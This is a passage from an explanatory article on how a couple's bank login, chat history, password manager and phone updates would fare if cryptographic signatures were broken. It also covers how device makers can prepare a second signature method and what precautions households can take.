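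Password managers and passkeys would help less than usual. Both normally protect people from fake websites by checking the site's domain name. With a forged certificate, an attacker can use the real name, so the password manager may fill in the password. A passkey would still keep its private key secret, but the attacker might get into the account during that one login. If the attacker could also forge the passkey's signatures, the website would have to stop accepting that kind of passkey.

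| | What is at risk | What a genuine update repairs | What the couple can change | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank login | Anything they type or view through a forged website | The browser stops accepting the broken signatures | The password, after signing out every device | The attacker's copy of what they typed or viewed |
| Chat history | New messages, if an attacker passes off his key as a friend's | The app checks keys with a new signature method | Their trust in a key, after checking it with the friend in person | The disclosure of messages they sent to the impostor |
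| Password manager | The master password, if they type it into a forged page | The app and browser reject forgeries | The master password, then the passwords in the vault | The theft of files the attacker copied |

A forged software update would be worse than a forged website. It could give the attacker the chat history stored on the phone, the vault whenever its owner opens it, and the bank account. New passwords typed on that phone would also go to the attacker, so the couple would need a clean device to change their passwords.

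Chat apps have some ways to catch a swapped key. In August, *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) described Signal's newest check, which is automatic. Users, their contacts and outside auditors together confirm that everyone sees the same public key for a given phone number or username.

Auditing systems like this usually depend on signatures, so after a signature break, two friends would do better to meet and compare their safety numbers, an older Signal feature for checking keys. Even that comparison would fail if the attacker could calculate a friend's private key from the public one, because the safety numbers would still match.

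### Trusting an update after a signature break

Following Schuler's instruction to install updates could be risky. A phone accepts an update only if its signature matches a public key the maker has already installed, so an attacker who can forge that signature could disguise spyware as the emergency repair.

The phone's maker can solve this if it starts before the break:

1. While the older signatures are still secure, the maker sends an ordinary update containing a public key for a second signature method.
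2. After that, the phone refuses any update without a valid signature from the second method.
3. If the older method fails, the maker can still send a repair that the phone can check, and a forged signature of the older kind is not enough to install spyware.

Hash-based signatures are a good choice for the second method because they do not rely on factoring, elliptic curves or lattices. The consultancy Talan (2026) reported in March that the NCSC considered them potentially very useful for signing software and firmware, the built-in software that runs a device's hardware.

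A phone that has missed the first of these updates cannot safely get the new key over the internet after the break. Its owner might have to take it to the maker's shop or replace it. The same applies to devices whose makers built the older key permanently into a chip. Owners therefore have a strong reason to turn on automatic updates now, even though nobody needs an emergency repair yet.

If the maker had not prepared a second method, the couple could reduce the risk but not remove it. A forged update has to reach the phone, so the attacker must control the connection or get into the maker's systems. Updating through the phone's own settings on a home network is safer than updating in the café, and much safer than following a link in a text message. But neither the settings menu nor the home network proves the update is genuine.

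In that situation, the couple should not install updates manually until they have confirmed the maker's instructions through more than one channel. With automatic updates on, a phone could install a forged update overnight. But turning them off would also block the real fix, so the couple should do that only if the maker tells them to. Schuler's order therefore works better when key agreement is broken than when signatures are broken.

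### Precautions worth taking anyway

Automatic updates, unique passwords and two-factor authentication are worth having even if no break comes, because they also protect against ordinary hacking. Portnoy told Skinner that people with an up-to-date browser should have nothing to worry about if their bank "has done its job".

Dehghantanha recommended retiring any phone, tablet or home router that no longer gets security updates, because it will never receive the new protection. Replacing these devices costs money, but they are already exposed to known bugs that attackers can use without breaking any cryptography.

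Skinner also suggested turning on alerts for logins, withdrawals and transfers, and setting a verbal password and a trusted contact for brokerage accounts. Americans can freeze their credit with the three credit bureaus, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in their name. These steps limit what a thief can do with stolen information, however he got it, but they don't make encryption stronger. For the couple, the alerts would probably be the most useful, since they could reveal a stolen password while the bank still had time to stop a payment.

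Dehghantanha also told people to stop emailing scans of passports, Social Security cards and tax returns, and to delete old ones from their inboxes. Not sending a document is one of the few things a consumer can do about "harvest now, decrypt later" without waiting for a company. Deleting an old scan protects it from someone who later breaks into the mailbox, but not from someone who recorded the email in transit.

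Drastic changes are harder to justify while no break exists. Ryan had warned administrators that hurried changes to keys and settings could do more harm than the lattice result, and households can make similar mistakes. Someone who hurriedly changes a password manager's master password and then forgets the new one could lose access to every account in the vault. Before changing it, the couple should check that they have a working recovery method, such as a printed code kept at home.
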